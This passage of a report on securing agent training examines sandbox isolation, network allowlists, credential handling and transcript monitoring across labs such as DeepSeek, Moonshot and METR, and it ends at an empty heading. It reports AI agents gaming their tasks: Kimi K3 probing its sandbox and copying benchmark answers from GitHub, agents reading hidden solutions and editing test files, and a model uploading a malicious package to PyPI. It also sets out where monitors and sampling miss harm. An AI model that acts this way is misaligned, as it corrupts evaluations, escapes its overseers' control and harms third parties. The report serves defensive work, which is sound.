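This argument is much weaker for smaller users. Some of Amazon's training runs used 16 GPUs and ran 128 attempts at once. At DeepSeek's density, 128 microVMs would occupy about a sixth of one server, though that server would be very large and carefully tuned. Sandboxes also cost little compared with GPUs. Yan and colleagues estimate that theirs cost 1.7–4.0% as much as the GPUs in the same runs. If microVMs quadrupled that cost, which is probably too pessimistic, the increase would be 5–12% of the GPU bill.

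Start-up time is now a fairly weak reason to avoid microVMs. Agent Sandbox's *Firecracker Sandbox*, a guide to an open-source sandbox manager for Kubernetes, gives a start-up time of about 125 milliseconds. Labs can shorten this by restoring a snapshot, a saved copy of a machine that has already started. In Amazon's tests, a microVM system called CubeSandbox restored a small sandbox in 0.08 seconds, while three systems that create containers through Kubernetes took between 1.45 and 2.46 seconds for larger sandboxes. Kubernetes' scheduling and network set-up probably accounted for much of the containers' time.

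Reliability under load may be the better objection. When Amazon's engineers requested 10,000 sandboxes at once from each service, CubeSandbox delivered 7,740 working ones and their own service delivered all 10,000. But they had tuned their own service more, and they acknowledge that their CubeSandbox installation may not have been the best possible.

### Six systems compared

Moonshot appears to have isolated agent code more strongly for Kimi K3 than for Kimi K2. Yan and colleagues report that Kimi K2 used Kubernetes, which normally runs containers, and that Kimi K3 used AgentENV, a platform built on Firecracker. According to the project's own description, kvcache-ai's *AgentENV*, the platform has handled 1.5 million task images in production. Open Source For You's *Moonshot AI, kvcache-ai Open Source AgentENV To Scale Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that Moonshot and kvcache-ai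 published the code on 27 July 2026 under a licence that lets almost anyone reuse it. DeepSeek has added some of its own storage software for microVMs to the same repository.

MarkTechPost's *Kimi AI and kvcache-ai Open Sources ‘AgentENV’* gives reported times of under 50 milliseconds to start or resume a sandbox from a snapshot and under 100 milliseconds to pause one. It adds that the documentation describes the software for controlling several machines as a prototype. That may deter a company, but a small group could probably manage with one machine.

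*InfiX-V1* (2026) describes a model with 209 billion parameters, trained on a cluster that its developer, InfiX AI, considers limited. Each task ran in its own microVM. InfiX AI and its partners built on E2B, an existing sandbox product, and added network policies and separate handling of credentials. They created more than 100,000 sandboxes during training and evaluation, about as many as one unit of DeepSeek's platform handles in an hour. At that volume, fitting fewer sandboxes on each server is a minor inconvenience.

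*LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an open framework from Huawei and the Chinese University of Hong Kong. The framework starts a fresh sandbox for every attempt, using Docker, Kubernetes or a cloud container service.

| System | Boundary around a sandbox | Other protection | Gap or unknown | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSec (DeepSeek) | Container, microVM or full virtual machine, depending on the task | Virtual machine around the containers; training servers on a separate network | Containers in the same virtual machine share a kernel | Huang and colleagues |
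| ROCK (Alibaba) | One sandbox per task, of an unnamed type | Separate network policy for each sandbox | Whether sandboxes share a kernel | *Let It Flow* |
| AgentENV (Moonshot) | Firecracker microVM | Snapshots for pausing and restoring | Control of several machines still a prototype | MarkTechPost |
| InfiX-V1 (InfiX AI) | MicroVM for each task, through E2B | Network policies; credentials kept separate | Exact network and credential rules | *InfiX-V1* |
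| Sandman (Amazon) | Container, with the agent's code running as root | Network guards and access tokens | Shared kernel and no system-call filter | Yan and colleagues |
| LEGO-RL (Huawei and CUHK) | Fresh sandbox for each attempt, usually a container | Network rules that the agent can't change; hidden tests | Strength depends on the service the user picks | Du and colleagues |

The size of the organisation doesn't predict the strength of the boundary. Amazon, by far the richest of the six, documents one of the weakest. Its engineers explain that a microVM for each sandbox requires either a whole physical server or nested virtualisation (running one virtual machine inside another). InfiX AI has much less computing power but got a stronger boundary by adopting someone else's software. All six developers chose to write about their sandboxes, though, so they are probably more careful than average.

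Alibaba's *Let It Flow* promises "multiple levels of isolation" but does not name the technology when describing how ROCK works. The tasks come with a Dockerfile, a recipe for building a container image, which suggests that ROCK runs them in containers. This is weak evidence, because AgentENV also loads container images but runs them as microVMs. After the ROME incident, it would be useful for anyone considering installing ROCK to know which technology it uses.

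Stronger isolation, such as a microVM, does not stop agents from misusing files inside their own sandbox. Before adding defences to LEGO-RL, Du and colleagues found agents reading the solution in the repository's history, at rates of 4.6–20.5%, and editing the test files, at rates of 2.4–19.4%. The framework now hides the history while the agent is working and withholds the tests until grading. The rates they found are among the few published measurements of how often agents take such shortcuts, and they confirm that the behaviour is common.

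### What open frameworks do by default

Most university groups will start from a downloaded training framework rather than build systems like these, so the framework's default settings matter more than its full list of features.

Du and colleagues compared ten other frameworks and recorded whether each could run its agents in sandboxes. Five could, including rLLM and SkyRL-Agent, the part of the SkyRL project that trains agents. Two more, verl and slime, offered partial or conditional support. Du and colleagues found no report of sandbox support for the remaining three. They were comparing their own product with its competitors, but they had little reason to misreport sandbox support, since five competitors also offer it.

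A tick in that table means that a framework supports sandboxes. It doesn't show whether a new user gets one automatically, whether it is a container or a microVM, or whether it can reach the internet. For verl, which many other projects build on, "conditional" support probably means that a group has to connect a sandbox itself. Du and colleagues do not rate SWE-smith or AgentGym-RL, a framework for training agents over many turns. SWE-smith mainly produces coding tasks, so isolation depends largely on the software that later runs them. No published comparison seems to cover default isolation. Checking the installation files of a dozen frameworks would take about a week and would help fill that gap.

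The direct evidence about defaults comes from Zhang and colleagues, who found several open repositories for training models on code that used no sandbox. They don't name or count the repositories, so their finding doesn't show how common this is. They also found that SandboxFusion, an open-source tool for running code that models write, by default permitted network access and let code open local files by their full path. A group that installed it and changed nothing could truthfully write in a paper that it had used a sandbox, even though the sandbox left the two most important routes open.

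Some of this has an innocent explanation. Early work on training models to code mostly used short puzzles, and a run might check many thousands of tiny programs. Starting a new container for each would have been slow, and the programs rarely needed network access. DeepSeek still gives such jobs its lightest sandbox. Software written for puzzles becomes a problem when a group connects it to an agent that can install packages and explore a file system. Zhang and colleagues add that developers may deliberately loosen restrictions when training requires tools, so the agents that can do the most may get the weakest confinement.

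Newer software may have better defaults. Hugging Face's *OpenEnv*, an open framework for building training environments, has a "container-first" design. It uses containers to make environments consistent and reproducible, and lists isolation as a separate benefit. Most small groups will probably end up with sandboxes this way, adopting containers for reproducibility and getting some security as well.

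### Why university clusters make this hard

Nearly all of the systems described so far are designed for people who control the machines they install them on, which university researchers usually don't. They share a cluster of servers with many other people, log in with ordinary accounts and submit jobs to a scheduler, which assigns each job processors and GPUs for a limited time. Their personal files are normally on shared storage that every server in the cluster can read.

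Docker fits badly into this arrangement. Its background service normally runs as root, so anyone who can send it commands can effectively take over the server and other people's data. Many administrators therefore offer Apptainer (formerly Singularity), which runs containers with no more permissions than the user already has.

Apptainer helps administrators protect a cluster from its users, but its usual defaults are bad at protecting a researcher's own files from the agent they are training. They leave the container on the host's network and make the researcher's home directory available inside it, so an agent could read the researcher's access keys without any special rights on the machine. Apptainer has options that hide the home directory and, on most clusters, cut off the network, but someone in the group has to know to use them.

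Other container tools can also run without root, but they generally rely on user namespaces, a Linux feature that some administrators turn off because it has exposed kernel bugs. MicroVMs need hardware virtualisation, which can also be unavailable. A cluster's servers are usually physical machines with processors that support it, but the administrators decide whether ordinary users may use it. On a rented cloud machine, the group has all the permissions it wants, but the machine is usually virtual already and may not support running another virtual machine inside it.

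DeepSeek's separation of training from execution is even harder to copy. When the scheduler allocates GPUs to a job, it normally allocates CPUs on the same server, so the obvious place to run the sandboxes is next to the training program, under the same account and perhaps one folder away from the saved model. A doctoral student can't install a network barrier between two sets of university servers.

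Some tools work without an administrator, including Landlock if the cluster's version of Linux is recent enough. agentenv's *Rewindable Environments for AI Agents* (unrelated to Moonshot's similarly named platform) advertises a tool that records an agent's files and restores them after a mistake, without root access or virtualisation. The tool could recover a folder that an agent deleted by mistake, but it can't retrieve a password that the agent has already sent somewhere.

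Renting a separate cloud machine for the sandboxes may be the best option for a group that can afford it. If the group runs its containers there and keeps its own files and keys elsewhere, it gets something like DeepSeek's arrangement, with a virtual machine around all the containers and the model on a different computer. The group wouldn't need nested virtualisation, although its cluster would have to permit the connection to the rented machine. The machine costs little compared with GPUs, but most of the academics in the survey that Allen and Taufer cite had no cloud budget.

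## How do they control what agents can reach on the network?

An agent can cause harm outside its sandbox without breaking out of it. If the sandbox lets traffic out, the agent can download an answer, upload a file, post on somebody's website or attack a stranger's server. A microVM with an open connection is no better than a container at preventing this. The unauthorised connection in the ROME incident was outgoing traffic. Labs therefore need rules for outgoing traffic as well as a strong sandbox. Even security specialists can get those rules wrong, as a test of Moonshot's Kimi K3 showed in August 2026.

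### The Kimi K3 test

Frontier Security, an American startup, was testing how well Moonshot's Kimi K3 could do defensive cybersecurity work. This was an evaluation rather than training, because Moonshot had already published the model and the test did not change its parameters. Frontier used an environment built with Inspect, an open-source framework for testing models from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI).

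*Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the model probed its surroundings and found that it could reach GitHub, where programmers share code. It copied the benchmark's official repository and searched the files for solutions instead of working through the challenges. Frontier had expected the environment to prevent outside access. The model needed only ordinary commands and an already open connection, and it did not attack anyone.

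Accounts differ on how open the network was. The Next Web's *China’s Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026) says outgoing access was left open. A Chinese newspaper report, 每日经济新闻's *Kimi K3“越狱”，跑到GitHub“抄答案”！是失控还是测试有漏洞？* (2026), says the sandbox blocked most websites but had an allowlist for maintaining software packages, which included GitHub. The newspaper's account fits better with a model that had to look around for a site it could reach. If it is right, the sandbox's network restrictions still let the model reach the answers.

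Frontier and AISI disagree about whose mistake this was. Frontier says that it ran Inspect's default sandbox without changing the settings, and that the leak was therefore in what AISI supplied. An AISI spokesperson called the company's claims "inaccurate and irresponsible" and said that users are responsible for configuring the software and that AISI publishes detailed guidance for doing so. Frontier repeated that it had used the defaults and said it had sent AISI the details privately. Moonshot declined to comment.

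Both may be right, because a test like this can have more than one set of defaults. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Sandboxing* guide, if a user supplies no configuration file, Inspect generates one that cuts the container off from the network. But a benchmark can come with its own configuration file, which replaces Inspect's. Unless that file closes the network, Docker's usual setting applies and outgoing traffic is open. A company could therefore download a benchmark, change nothing and end up with an open network. The guide now explains this clearly, though the institute may have added the explanation after the dispute.

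One version of Inspect Evals' *Cybench* page names two different default sandboxes for Cybench, a set of hacking challenges that can run in Inspect. A warning says the benchmark now uses a Kubernetes sandbox by default because it can filter domains, but a heading a few lines down labels the Docker sandbox, which has unrestricted network access, as the default. Users who choose Docker must at least acknowledge the risk first. Frontier may have been using a different benchmark, but the same confusion over defaults could easily arise elsewhere.

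There is little evidence for the argument by Frontier's chief executive, Yaron Singer, that Kimi K3 took the shortcut because it lacked the internal guardrails of other advanced models. AISI reported in July that every model it tested sometimes tried to cheat on its cybersecurity evaluations, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), and the figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 12.6%. Frontier's own researchers warned that other models with similar access could probably find the same shortcut, Reuters reported, which casts doubt on the idea that Kimi K3 is unusual.

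Moonshot had anticipated the general problem, warning in its technical report of 27 July that more capable agents explore their environments more aggressively and may try to hack their rewards, according to 每日经济新闻. The company had adopted microVMs because of kernel crashes in early experiments with containers. MicroVMs were a good response to the crashes, but a microVM with the same allowlist would still have let the model copy the same repository.

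In training, a leak like Frontier's would also teach the model to look for solutions to copy. Before Du and colleagues added defences to LEGO-RL, agents downloaded the reference solution in 1.9% of cases. At that rate, a run of 26,000 episodes would include about 500 such downloads.

### Open networks, allowlists and who can change them

Many rented sandboxes have an open network unless the customer closes it. E2B's *Internet access* and Novita AI's *Sandbox internet access* both describe outgoing access as on by default, with a single setting to turn it off. This is a poor default for RL, where the agent makes thousands of attempts and earns a reward for finding whatever it can reach. It is convenient, because downloads and installations work the first time, and it may be reasonable for a company building a product.

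DeepSeek sets network rules for each task. The program that requests a sandbox also lists what the sandbox may reach. In Huang and colleagues' example, the sandbox may use PyPI, the main repository of Python packages, but not npm, its JavaScript counterpart. Small filtering programs for each sandbox reject traffic to any address, port or protocol outside the list. The platform can change the list during a task, for instance to withdraw access to packages once the agent has installed what it needs.

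This is much safer than an open network, but somebody has to decide what each kind of task needs. A filter that works on addresses can also only allow or block a whole site such as GitHub, not allow one repository and block the one that contains the answers.

An allowlist is useful only if the agent can't edit it. Agents often run as root inside their sandboxes, and root can turn off a firewall that runs in the same sandbox. LEGO-RL puts the firewall in a sidecar, a separate container that runs beside the agent's. The sidecar has the privileges needed to set network rules, which the agent lacks. The agent probably can't remove DeepSeek's filters either, since filters of this type run in the kernel and root inside a container can't normally remove them.

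A small group is more likely to forget a setting than to have an agent attack its firewall. LEGO-RL is built on Harbor, an open framework for running agents in containers, which guards well against such mistakes. Harbor's *Network Policy* explains that each task can request a public network, no network or an allowlist. Harbor refuses to run a task if the sandbox service can't enforce the requested policy, and an empty allowlist blocks everything. But leaving one line out of a custom Docker configuration opens the network.

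Labs also have to decide who can give agents network access. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, runs Inspect on a platform called Hawk. According to METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation*, sandboxes on Hawk have no internet access by default. At the standard level, a task's own configuration file can grant access. At the strict level, only the settings for the whole evaluation can, and Hawk won't run a task that requests access those settings don't allow. The strict level would probably have protected Frontier, because it stops a downloaded benchmark from granting itself access.

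These controls apply only to traffic from the sandbox. The UK AI Security Institute warns that Inspect's web search tool works outside the sandbox, so an agent in a completely sealed container may still be able to search the internet.

### Why packages are a hard case

Coding agents need package repositories for much of their work. But a package repository is also a large public collection of finished programs, and almost anyone can add to it.

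An allowlist can still let answers in through the package services it permits. When DeepSeek's agents searched for existing solutions, some used a download service for Go packages to get code hosted on GitHub. If an allowlist blocks GitHub but permits that service, agents can still get code hosted there. Malicious packages can come in the same way, which is one possible explanation for the ROME incident.

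Agents with network access can also harm people outside the lab. In one of Anthropic's security tests, a model with unintended internet access uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, where strangers could have installed it, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位's *Kimi K3也失控了…学霸AI逃离沙箱只为找答案* (2026)). A misconfigured test environment had given the model that access, and the same thing happened with a Meta model in a test at the evaluator Irregular. An allowlist wouldn't necessarily have prevented the upload, because agents can upload packages to the same PyPI they download from.

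METR has gone further than most in closing this gap. On many of its strict sandboxes, a proxy (a go-between for the agent's web traffic) lets the agent read from permitted sites but not upload to them. For example, the agent can copy a repository from GitHub but can't send changes back. METR acknowledges that this is incomplete, since an agent can still send information out in the address of a page it requests.

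Ready-made allowlists tend to be broad. The defaults for Docker's coding-agent sandboxes include PyPI, npm, GitHub and the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds, according to Collabnix's workshop page *Network policy*. This is convenient for programmers, but in training, GitHub alone could expose the answers to many coding tasks. Anyone can rent space in those clouds, so the agent may also be able to reach far more than the short list suggests.

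The best solution is usually to install everything before the agent starts. For Microsoft's own sandboxes, its *Network and isolation* page recommends installing the packages online and then continuing offline. LEGO-RL packs the software needed for grading into the task image, so the tests don't depend on the network either. Preparing images in advance also saves time. In a comparison of 50 pairs, Du and colleagues found that a prebuilt image was ready in a median of 1.04 seconds, against 36.2 seconds for one built on the spot.

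Some tasks can't work this way because the agent has to discover which package it needs. A private mirror, a copy of the package repository that the lab controls, is a reasonable compromise. If the lab freezes the mirror at the date of the task, the agent can install what a programmer could have installed then, but not a later release that contains the answer. The agent also can't publish anything to the outside world. A full copy of PyPI would be far too large for most university groups, but a mirror of the few thousand packages their tasks use should be manageable.

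### Agents that have to browse

Some researchers let agents practise using websites on copies that run on the researchers' own machines. WebArena, a well-known benchmark for web agents, supplies working imitations of a shop, a discussion forum and a code-hosting site. Agents can place orders in the imitation shop without making real purchases. Researchers can reset the shop after every attempt, and the scores aren't affected by what a real shop has in stock.

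But few such copies exist, and they are tidier than the real web, which has pop-ups, broken pages and constant redesigns. An agent trained only on copies may do badly on the real web. Saved pages are a cheaper alternative for agents that only read, but the agent can follow only links to pages that someone has saved.

Live websites belong to people who haven't agreed to take part in an experiment. The most likely harm is that agents send a site too many requests. If each of 26,000 episodes loads 20 pages from the same site, the run makes 520,000 requests, and RL tends to run many attempts at the same task at once. A large company would hardly notice, but a small charity's server might stop working. A website that blocks the agents may also block other people who share their network address, because traffic from a cluster often leaves through a single address, as it does on METR's platform.

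Smaller labs have published little about how they control their agents' network access, but some precautions are fairly obvious. A lab can save each page the first time an agent requests it and serve the saved copy afterwards. It can also limit the number of requests per site, follow each site's published rules for automated visitors, and include a contact address so that the site's administrator can reach a person. Agents in training shouldn't create accounts, post, buy things or submit forms on real sites unless the site's owner has agreed.

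A read-only proxy like METR's can enforce much of that last rule because it refuses most requests that would change something. It can't fully enforce the rule, since some badly built sites change a record when a visitor opens a link.

An accidental intrusion can harm its victim as much as a deliberate one, because the company has to change its passwords and check its databases either way. Intent may still matter a great deal to a court. KQED asked Hamza Chaudhry, who works on AI and national security at the Future of Life Institute, to imagine that a foreign state had deliberately done what OpenAI's software did to another company this summer. He replied that people would probably call it cyber-espionage and treat it as a crime.

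### Passwords and keys

Network access becomes much more dangerous when the agent also has a password. No cloud or university account should be available inside the sandbox. A university login often gives access to email, shared storage and the cluster, and a researcher usually can't restrict it to one task. Keys can also get in by accident, for example through Apptainer's default settings.

The key for the model is a common exception, because some agent programs run inside the sandbox and must contact the model from there. METR avoids this by running the program that controls the agent outside the sandbox. That program makes every call to the model, using a short-lived token, and the sandbox has neither a key nor the address of the model's server. For its own sandboxes, Docker uses a proxy that adds the key to a request after it leaves the sandbox.

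The University of Cambridge's *Docker sandboxes for agentic AI* gives similar advice to people who use coding agents. The login token stays on the host machine. Each project starts with a short allowlist, which project members extend in a small file kept beside the code. A research group could adopt both ideas without much work, though the guidance isn't about training.

If the key stays outside, the agent can't steal it but can still use whatever access the proxy provides. The key should therefore permit as little as possible. It should be read-only if the task allows it, limited to one service, and have a spending cap if it costs money to use. It should also expire soon after the episode ends, whereas a personal access key that a researcher pastes into a configuration file may work for months. In one of LEGO-RL's training runs, 99% of attempts finished within about 53 minutes, so a two-hour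 key would have been ample.

Many cloud providers run an internal service that gives programs on a rented machine temporary credentials for the customer's account on request. This is useful for ordinary software, but an untrusted agent could use the credentials to access the account. METR blocks two such Amazon services for every sandbox on its main system. A group that rents a separate machine for its sandboxes should do the same, or give the machine's account no permissions.

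### A test before each run

A group can check most of this in a few minutes. It starts one sandbox exactly as the training program would, with the same image, user account and settings, and waits until set-up finishes, because the network rules may change then. A short script inside the sandbox then makes the following attempts.

| Attempt from inside the sandbox | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Open a page on a permitted site | Works, if the task permits any |
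| Open an ordinary website, by name and by numeric address | Fails |
| Open the site where the task's solutions are published | Fails |
| Upload a harmless file to a permitted site, using the group's own test account | Fails |
| Contact the training server, shared storage or another sandbox | Fails |
| Request credentials from the cloud provider's internal service | Fails |
| Search the files and settings for passwords and keys | Finds only what the task needs |

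The first attempt checks that the script itself works. If the image has no program for opening web pages, every attempt will fail, and the network will look closed even if it's open. For a task with no permitted sites, the group can check the script by running it once in a sandbox with open network access.

The script should also wait for a reply from the destination itself. On some of METR's sandboxes, the proxy accepts a connection before it has reached the destination, so a test that only checks whether a connection opens would show every destination as reachable. Tools that work outside the sandbox, such as web search, need a separate check.

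Ideally, the training program runs the script itself and does not start if any result is wrong. The group should repeat the test whenever someone changes the image, the allowlist or the sandbox service.

Which websites researchers try matters more than how many. If Frontier's sandbox did block most sites, researchers who tried only a news site would have failed to connect and concluded that the network was closed.

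## What do they watch during training, and who reads the alerts?

Every group that trains an agent watches something, even if only a graph of the reward. A group can also track other training curves, collect telemetry from its machines and network, run automatic checks for reward hacking, and have people or other models read transcripts. Smaller labs have written a fair amount about catching agents that cheat, but very little about who gets an alert when an agent does something worse.

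### Training curves

A training curve plots a number, such as the average reward or the length of an episode, during training. The training software records these numbers anyway, and the curve is good at showing that a run has broken. In one run by Du and colleagues, the score on held-out tasks fell from 0.556 to 0.150. A fault in setting up the tasks caused the drop, although the model seemed to be getting worse, and only 60 of 172 episodes had reached the grading stage. In another run, all 1,024 episodes ended after a single turn because the software that reads the model's commands couldn't parse their format.

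Curves are much worse at showing misbehaviour, because successful reward hacking pushes the reward up. *Arctic-SWE* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, warns that agents use a network shortcut more and more during training if it earns them rewards. It cites an audit that closed two such shortcuts, the public web and the repository's history. One frontier model's score on SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult software tasks, fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the auditors' own model from 74.7% to 54.0%. If shortcuts like these had opened up during training, the curve would have risen as though the agent were getting better at the tasks.

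Late discovery is expensive, because the lab then has to retrain the model as well as close the shortcut.

### Machine and network telemetry

Telemetry covers every episode, regardless of what the model writes about its own actions, and reading it doesn't require a language model. The firewall alert in the ROME case, which was telemetry, revealed something nobody on the team had been looking for.

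How much monitoring catches depends on the alert rules. In UK AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, the institute's engineers ran agents on a test copy of their own research platform and told them to reach data that an ordinary researcher shouldn't see. A basic commercial alert system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity. A more advanced one, with a sensor on each machine, flagged some of it, including unexpected traffic and repeated attempts to assume credentials. These agents were attacking on purpose, so the result may not apply to a training run that goes wrong by accident. Still, if a small group has an alert system, it is probably closer to the basic one.

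A telemetry alert also gives only a time, a machine and an address, so someone has to work out which episode caused it, as the ROME team did by comparing timestamps. This is far easier if the sandbox software writes the episode's identifier into every log entry.

### Automatic checks for reward hacking

The simplest checks search each episode for known shortcuts. *One to More, More to One* (2026), another paper on coding agents, describes scanning complete transcripts for four things: searches for the repository the task came from, attempts to copy it, downloads of ready-made patches, and requests for the exact version that contains the fix. The researchers had first audited unrestricted pilot runs and seen agents take such shortcuts. Rules like these take little enough computing to run on every episode, but they find only the shortcuts that somebody has listed.

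*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a more ambitious system at Xiaomi. Before training, a separate "hack agent" tries to cheat in each environment. It found many routes that the researchers had never seen, and they closed these and reran the agent until it found no more. During training, a grading model compares attempts at the same coding task and sets the reward to zero for any it confirms as a hack. Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of episodes throughout. This is a good result, but each update used about 25,000 episodes, so even 1% would be 250 hacks per update, and the 2% figure leaves out any hacks the grader missed.

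Setting the reward to zero keeps the model from learning from the hack, even if nobody is monitoring the run or ever hears about what happened.

*Tmax* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026), from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, checked the training tasks instead of the episodes. A language model reviewed the generated tasks and flagged 76.4% for tests too weak to enforce a correct solution and 10.9% for giving away the answer in the agent's starting files. After another pass to repair the tasks, the trained model's score on one benchmark rose from 59.8% to 65.6%. Small groups may be more willing to run this kind of check than most other kinds, since it also improves results.

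None of these checks would necessarily catch an agent that solved its task honestly and mined cryptocurrency on the side.

### Reading transcripts

A transcript shows what the agent did and often why. In one of Xiaomi's examples, an agent had to fix a bug in pytest, a common Python testing tool. It wondered whether there was "a more recent fix", installed a newer release of pytest and read its source code. In a firewall log, this would have looked like an ordinary package download.

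Transcripts are hard to review because they are so long. By the end of one of Du and colleagues' runs, the average response in an episode was about 90,900 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), roughly the length of a short novel. Even CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, found it infeasible to read every transcript from its evaluations by hand, so it used language models to look for cheating.

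Estimates of how well models spot misbehavior in agent transcripts vary widely. METR (2025) assembled 10,919 transcripts and tested monitors on the ones people had checked. The best monitors caught 80–90% of the bad runs while wrongly flagging 5% of the good ones. METR warns that many of its examples were obvious because it had instructed the models to misbehave.

*BenchShield* (2026) reports a far worse result. A model that read 40 transcripts, without any records from the host machine or the grader, missed 65% of the hacks and wrongly flagged 62.5% of the clean runs, which is worse than random guessing. The sample is small, but the result suggests that a transcript alone is sometimes not enough to tell hacks from clean runs.

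A group can easily overestimate how well its monitor works. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), two model judges agreed with each other on 93.6% of runs, but each matched the human label in only 19 of 25 clear cases. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge that its developers tuned until it agreed with people 80% of the time on 15 code directories. On the full set of 54 repositories, agreement fell to 51.9%. A group should therefore test its monitor on transcripts it didn't use for tuning.

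Some harm never reaches the transcript at all, such as a miner hidden in a package that the agent installs.

### What published papers report

Four recent papers give some idea of normal practice among open-weight labs, companies and university groups. Two, Xiaomi's and Du and colleagues', describe transcript review as a regular part of training. Xiaomi audits transcripts throughout the run. Du and colleagues built a live display that links each change in the training curves to the episodes behind it, and their workflow ends with researchers reviewing that evidence.

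DeepSeek is harder to classify. Huang and colleagues write that they strengthened observability to spot new problems, and their list of incidents is so specific that somebody must have examined what the agents did. But in their account of the misbehaviour, they don't say who reads the transcripts or how often. The main text of the fourth paper, by Ivison and colleagues, shows how many steps the agents took and how much they wrote as training went on, but doesn't mention transcript review or security monitoring.

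Four hand-picked papers can't represent the field, so two out of four shouldn't be read as a rate. None of these accounts of monitoring mentions a security alert or a person on call, which is more telling.

Other papers mention transcripts because the transcripts showed cheating. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports agents that copied finished code out of a leftover build folder, and *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) reports agents that used a package installer to download the source code they were meant to write. Both teams then closed the leaks. Adding such papers to the count would be misleading, because they stand out for having found cheating.

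The training frameworks show a similar gap. Du and colleagues compared their framework with ten others and credited only rLLM with full support for monitoring runs and diagnosing failures. They gave verl and Agent Lightning partial credit and found nothing reported for the other seven. For defences against reward hacking, they found partial support in two and nothing reported in eight. A "not reported" entry can go out of date quickly. Agent Lightning is among those eight, but the comparison used a 2025 version, and the 2026 paper describes two such defences.

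Cheating spoils researchers' results, so they have a reason to look for it. An agent that probes the university's network while solving its tasks correctly doesn't affect the results, so researchers have little reason to mention in a paper about those results whether anyone was watching for such probing.

### Tools for searching transcripts

A small group doesn't have to write its own software for this. Inspect Scout is an open-source tool that can search thousands of transcripts in parallel, according to UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*. The institute built it with the company Meridian Labs. Users write "scanners" that each look for one thing. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout* describes two main types. One asks a language model a question about the transcript, and the other searches for text such as "password" or "token", which costs almost nothing.

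Scout can read RL episodes, but the group first has to convert them to Scout's database format, as Meridian Labs' *Transcripts* explains. The conversion probably takes most of the effort. After that, a couple of settings shuffle the transcripts and limit how many Scout reads.

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), the paper behind the institute's recommended process, supplies three extra scanners to start from, which look for refusals, signs that the model has detected that it is being tested, and commands that don't exist. A group that wants to find reward hacking or strange network use has to write its own scanners. METR has done so for its evaluations, and its *Running Scout Scans* lists scanners for reward hacking, deliberate underperformance and broken environments.

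The choice of model also matters. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026) used Scout to check whether models' reasoning held together. DeepSeek V4 Flash often failed to answer in the required format, and the results remained unsatisfactory until it was replaced with Claude Opus 4.6, a much more expensive model. A cheap model may well be good enough to notice something more obvious, such as an agent downloading the answer.

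Docent, from the research lab Transluce, seems better suited to a group that doesn't yet know what it is looking for. According to Transluce's *Analysis Plans*, the user asks a question in ordinary English, and a coding agent turns it into a series of steps. A query selects the transcripts, a language model reads them one at a time, and another step sorts the findings into groups. Transluce's *Welcome to Docent* suggests using it to compare an agent's behaviour at different points in training. Transluce also warns that a model asked to compare two transcripts will tend to find a difference even if there is none.

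Both tools work on saved transcripts. A group that wants warnings during a run has to schedule the scans itself and decide where the results go. It should also remove any passwords or keys before it sends transcripts to an outside model.

### How many transcripts are enough?

Suppose a run has a million episodes, each as long as those at the end of the run by Du and colleagues, and using a model to read them costs $1 per million tokens (a round number for illustration). Reading every episode would cost about $91,000, and reading a random 1% about $900. Most small groups could afford only the sample.

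The chance that a sample catches something is simple to calculate. Let $f$ be the fraction of transcripts that the group checks, and $r$ the share of harmful episodes that a check recognises. The group catches any particular harmful episode with probability $f \cdot r$, because the episode has to be in the sample and the check has to work. It therefore misses that episode with probability $1 - fr$. If there are $k$ harmful episodes and the checks are independent, it misses all of them with probability $(1-fr)^k$, so the chance of catching at least one is

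$$1-(1-fr)^k.$$

With $f = 1\%$ and $r = 80\%$, the chance is about 33% for 50 harmful episodes and 91% for 300. The next table adds a larger sample and a weaker monitor that catches 35%, as the one in *BenchShield* did.

| Share checked | Share of harmful episodes recognised | 1 harmful episode | 50 harmful episodes | 300 harmful episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | 0.8% | 33% | 91% |
| 1% | 35% | 0.35% | 16% | 65% |
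| 10% | 80% | 8% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 35% | 3.5% | 83% | over 99.9% |

Sampling is therefore good for finding frequent behavior but very poor for finding a single serious incident. A 1% sample will reveal almost at once that an agent looks up answers in 2% of episodes, but it will almost certainly miss the only agent in the whole run that breaks into another machine.

The formula also somewhat overestimates the chance of detection, because the checks aren't independent. A monitor that can't detect one kind of harm will probably miss every instance of it. Suppose the monitor always detects 80% of the kinds of harm and never detects the rest, and all 300 harmful episodes are of the same kind. The chance of catching at least one is $0.8 \times (1-0.99^{300})$, or about 76% instead of 91%, and reading more transcripts can't raise it above 80%.

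### What false alarms cost

Even a monitor that wrongly flags only 0.1% of clean episodes would produce 1,000 false alerts over a million episodes. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would take one person about 167 hours, or roughly four working weeks. If the run also contained 50 harmful episodes and the monitor caught 40, about one alert in 26 would be real.

No monitor described here is that precise. At the 5% false-alarm rate in METR's tests, the same run would produce 50,000 false alerts, and only one alert in 1,250 would be real. Reviewing the false alerts would take one person about four years. Checking only a 1% sample would cut them to about 500, but the group would then catch, on average, less than half of one harmful episode.

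A university-sized run is smaller, though by less than one might expect. Ivison and colleagues normally trained for 500 updates, with 8 tasks per update and 32 attempts at each task, or at least 128,000 episodes. A false-alert rate of 0.1% would produce 128 false alerts over such a run, and a rate of 5% would produce 6,400. Their runs typically took one to two days.

A stricter threshold would reduce false alerts, but the monitor would also miss more harm. A group could have a stronger model recheck whatever a weaker one flags, which helps as long as the two don't make the same mistakes. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) proposes ranking alarms for people to review, without dismissing any automatically. The ranking would help a tired reviewer decide where to start, but the group would still need someone to do the reviewing.

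### Who is there to answer

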